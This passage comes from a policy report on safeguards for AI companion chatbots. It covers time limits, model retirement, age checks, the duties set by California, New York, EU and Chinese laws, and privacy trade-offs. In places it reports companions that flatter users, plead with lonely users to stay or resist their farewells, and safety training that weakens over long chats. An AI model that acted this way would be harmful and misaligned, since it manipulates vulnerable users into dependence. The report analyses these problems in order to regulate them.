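Most companion users already know that they are talking to software, and Wenger and colleagues found that knowing this doesn't stop people from feeling heard. For these users, a reminder is mainly an interruption. It could help someone who has lost track of time, but it could also be painful for someone who is there because nobody else is awake.

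Time limits are a more direct measure. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety training can degrade as a conversation gets longer, which is a good reason to end very long sessions whether or not the user is dependent. Zhao and colleagues' trial of two weeks without AI assistants gives some indirect support for limits, though mainly for people who use ChatGPT for work.

The choice of threshold matters a great deal. Several laws require a reminder after three hours of continuous chat. By spring, Adam Raine was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT, but this was spread over hundreds of chats, so he might never have seen a three-hour reminder. A two-hour daily cap would have roughly halved his use. Neither measure would have affected Wongbandue, whose whole exchange was about a thousand words, or Hanna, who chats for an hour most evenings.

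A limit can also cut someone off during a crisis. A sensible design would let a conversation about suicide continue at least until the user reached a person.

### Replacing an old companion

Cheong and colleagues quote a user who posted, "I lost my only friend overnight", when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice.

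Besides giving notice, a company could run the old and new versions side by side for a while, let users keep their chat histories, and change the personality in small steps. All of this costs money, and keeping a sycophantic model available prolongs whatever harm it does. Nobody seems to have tested which of these measures reduces distress. The simplest precaution is to avoid building a companion that begs people to stay, because users will find that kind hardest to lose.

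### Age limits

Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats with its characters in November 2025, after a few weeks of shrinking daily limits. The ban removes both the risk and any benefit on that service for every minor it identifies. Teenagers can still move to another app, perhaps one with fewer safeguards.

A company also has to find out who is under 18. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that California will rely mainly on phones and computers that ask for a user's age when someone sets up an account, then pass an age bracket to each app. For chatbots used in a web browser, the state's proposed rules allow government identification, age estimates from a photograph of the face, or cryptographic methods that confirm only whether someone is a minor, but they don't accept a ticked box. Adults will therefore have to give up some privacy so that companies can recognise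 children.

Age limits leave out most of the people in the best-documented cases. Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine were minors, but Pierre, Wongbandue and Stein-Erik Soelberg were adults.

### What the laws require

Lawmakers moved quickly in 2025 and 2026. The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Law | Whom it protects | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | All users, with extra rules for known minors | Disclosure where a user could mistake the chatbot for a person; a published suicide protocol; break reminders for minors every three hours | In force since January 2026 |
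| California, Adam's Law (SB 1119) | Under-18s | Age checks, risk assessments, audits, time limits, memory off by default, limits on emotional conduct | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July |
| New York, Article 47 | All users | Detection of suicidal statements and referral to help; regular reminders that the companion is AI | In force since November 2025 |
| New York, S9051-B | Under-18s | Ban on 12 "unsafe" features | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
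| EU AI Act | All users | No harmful manipulation; disclosure that the user is dealing with AI | Ban since February 2025, disclosure since August 2026 |
| China's interim measures | All users, with extra rules for minors and older people | Warnings about dependence, intervention in emergencies, easy exit | In force since 15 July 2026 |

The two older American laws mostly require warnings and crisis referrals, but they differ in who can enforce them. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under New York's law, while California's lets injured users sue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. Those users can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025).

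From July 2027, SB 243 also requires companies to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number is a poor measure of safety. If OpenAI's count is right, Adam Raine's account alone would have added more than 100 referrals to the total. A rising number could mean that a company was detecting danger better, that more of its users were in danger, or that its software was raising more false alarms.

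Adam's Law, which California named after him, regulates the relationship itself. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, with OpenAI's support. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from doing any of the following with a child:

- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- expressing romantic interest
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
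- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- praising the child out of proportion to the context
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to come back often
- discouraging the child from taking a health or safety worry to a suitable adult

Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can chat for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, with push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations turned off. The daily limit covers all the companion chatbots that one company controls, but no others, so a teenager who reaches it can switch to a competitor's.

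Under California's new chatbot rules, companies that find a credible and imminent threat of self-harm will have to either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, describes this more broadly as a duty to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies will also have to tell a parent, where practicable, once they know that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

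Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special rules for minors, including the three-hour reminder, apparently on 1 January 2027, but the section that replaces them doesn't start until 1 July. For those six months, California's children could have fewer specific protections than they have now.

New York's Article 47 also applies to companions for adults. It requires companions to detect and respond to suicidal statements and to remind users that they are talking to AI, according to Fenwick's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. The law defines a companion partly by how it uses a model of the user, such as by remembering earlier interactions and asking unsolicited questions about emotions, according to Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws*.

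Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second law, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), on 28 October 2026. It bans twelve features for minors, including flattery, personal opinions, emotional appeals, unprompted questions about the user's feelings, and output suggesting that the chatbot has human emotions. The ban covers nearly any chatbot that holds an ongoing conversation, with exceptions for narrow uses such as customer service. Companies must withhold these features from each user until they have checked that user's age, and each violation can cost up to $25,000.

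Under a strict reading, the rule on questions could forbid a chatbot from asking a bereaved 15-year-old who the second bowl of soup was for. That question is kind, but it also drew Hanna into an hour of confiding. New York has decided that for children, the risk of being drawn in matters more than the kindness. Nobody has tested a chatbot built to these rules, so it is unclear how much comfort it would still give.

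Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that Congress has done little to regulate AI. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. An executive order that December set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. The order also proposed federal legislation to override state AI laws, but exempted child-safety laws from that proposal. This exemption may be one reason states have concentrated on children.

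The EU has no law specifically on companions. Its AI Act bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, and systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. A companion that pleads with a lonely user to stay might fall under either ban, but a regulator would have to show significant harm, and loneliness is not on the list of vulnerabilities. The Act also restricts "emotion recognition", but defines it as inferring emotions from biometric data such as a face or voice, so the definition doesn't cover a chatbot that infers sadness from typed words.

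China's measures come closest to regulating dependence in adults. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that providers may not cater to users so much that they induce emotional dependence and damage real relationships, or design a service to replace social contact. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives. When a user asks to leave, the service must end the conversation promptly, which would outlaw the replies to farewells that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. Providers must also give notice before shutting down a service.

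The measures require providers to warn users who show signs of excessive dependence. City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), shows that providers must also display a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use, whether or not the user seems dependent. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but regulators can also order a provider to stop the service.

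### How protecting users requires knowing more about them

To warn users who are becoming dependent, a company has to track how they behave and what they say, which gives it more personal data to leak, sell or exploit. A chatbot that detects when a user is in a low mood may also seem to care more, and so strengthen the bond it is supposed to limit.

New York and California have resolved this differently for children. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that she has been thinking about suicide, then writes on Thursday that she feels calm at last and has given away her dog. The second message is alarming because of what she said in the first.

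New York's new law bars features that use information about a minor's health, well-being or personal life if the chatbot acquired it more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. It has no exception for safety. A company could argue that Article 47, still in force, requires it to look for danger, but that duty concerns suicidal thoughts the user expresses, and Thursday's message contains none. California's law also requires memory to be off by default, but it doesn't count information needed to keep a child safe as memory. The chatbot could therefore connect the two messages in California, but perhaps not in New York.

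California's exception seems better for this girl, but a company could easily stretch it by describing almost any fact about a troubled teenager as relevant to her safety. New York's rule is simpler to check, but it protects privacy less than it seems to, because it restricts only what a chatbot uses. The company could still store chats like the ones Character.AI put up for auction.

One way to limit the damage is to separate the monitoring program from the companion chatbot. The monitor would read the conversations and pass on only a risk score, such as "high". The chatbot would have no access to the user's history, so it couldn't use it to charm them. The company could then delete the old messages and keep the score. But a score can be as sensitive as the messages behind it, and Character.AI planned to sell its risk scores along with the chats.

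Laws can also require companies to keep personal data for longer or collect more of it. Adam's Law requires a company to keep the relevant conversations for at least three years in cases where it must act on serious self-harm. That helps a family find out what happened, but it also means that a record of a child's crisis can stay on a server until she is an adult. China requires providers to contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user's life is in danger, so they have to collect those contacts' details when people register.

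The effect on the bond may be the more manageable part of the problem. When Kirk and colleagues gave a chatbot memory, it seemed slightly more like a friend but no more likeable. A chatbot can also act on what it infers without drawing attention to it. For example, it could draw on Hanna's history to ask, "Would you like to ring your sister tonight?" Saying "I know you better than anyone, and I can tell you're hurting" would use that history to make a claim on her, which Adam's Law would forbid if she were a child.

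The alleged flags on Adam Raine's messages suggest that better protection does not always require closer modelling of the user. Companies can act on explicit statements without a long-term profile. They could get good at that before asking for more data to find subtler signs, especially since most alarms from a detector of emotional dependence would be false at the error rates worked out earlier. A gentle question is a reasonable response to a weak signal, but calling a user's mother should require much stronger evidence.

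Adults could also choose their own safeguards in advance. On a good day, Hanna might name her sister as a contact, choose what would justify a message to her, and review what the chatbot has stored. This would protect her privacy better than secret monitoring. But someone who is becoming paranoid may withdraw permission just when it is needed, and the most isolated users may have nobody to name.

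### People who have little else

Restrictions could take support away from people who can't easily replace it, including those who can't afford professional help and the few who say a chatbot helped keep them from suicide. A gay teenager with hostile parents may have good reasons to tell a chatbot he is gay before he tells anyone at home, and a rule that alerts parents could put him in danger.

Lawmakers have partly accepted this. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, because he feared it could lead to a total ban on minors using chatbots. Adam's Law excuses a company from notifying a parent if doing so could put the child at risk of serious harm, and allows chatbots to give children information about abuse and neglect.

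Defenders of the restrictions can reply that most of them limit what a chatbot may do to keep people using it, but leave people free to talk to it. Some evidence supports this. Rubin and colleagues found that an AI label detracted much less from expressions of understanding than from claims to care. A chatbot could stop telling Hanna it had missed her and still help her find words for her husband's last weeks.

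The reply is weaker where a rule ends access, and Adam's Law could unintentionally do that. Eichen and Leong point out that a company that identifies and excludes minors avoids most of the law's duties, though it must still check ages and publish a description of how it does so. A small company may well find this cheaper than risk assessments, parental controls and independent audits, and close its service to teenagers.

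Whether they would be worse off depends on what they did instead. Texting a fellow student and regular phone calls from trained callers have both reduced loneliness, but somebody has to arrange them. None of the six laws in the table funds this kind of contact. A state that bars teenagers from a chatbot could at least make sure that the lonely ones have a person to talk to, and study how those who lose access fare.
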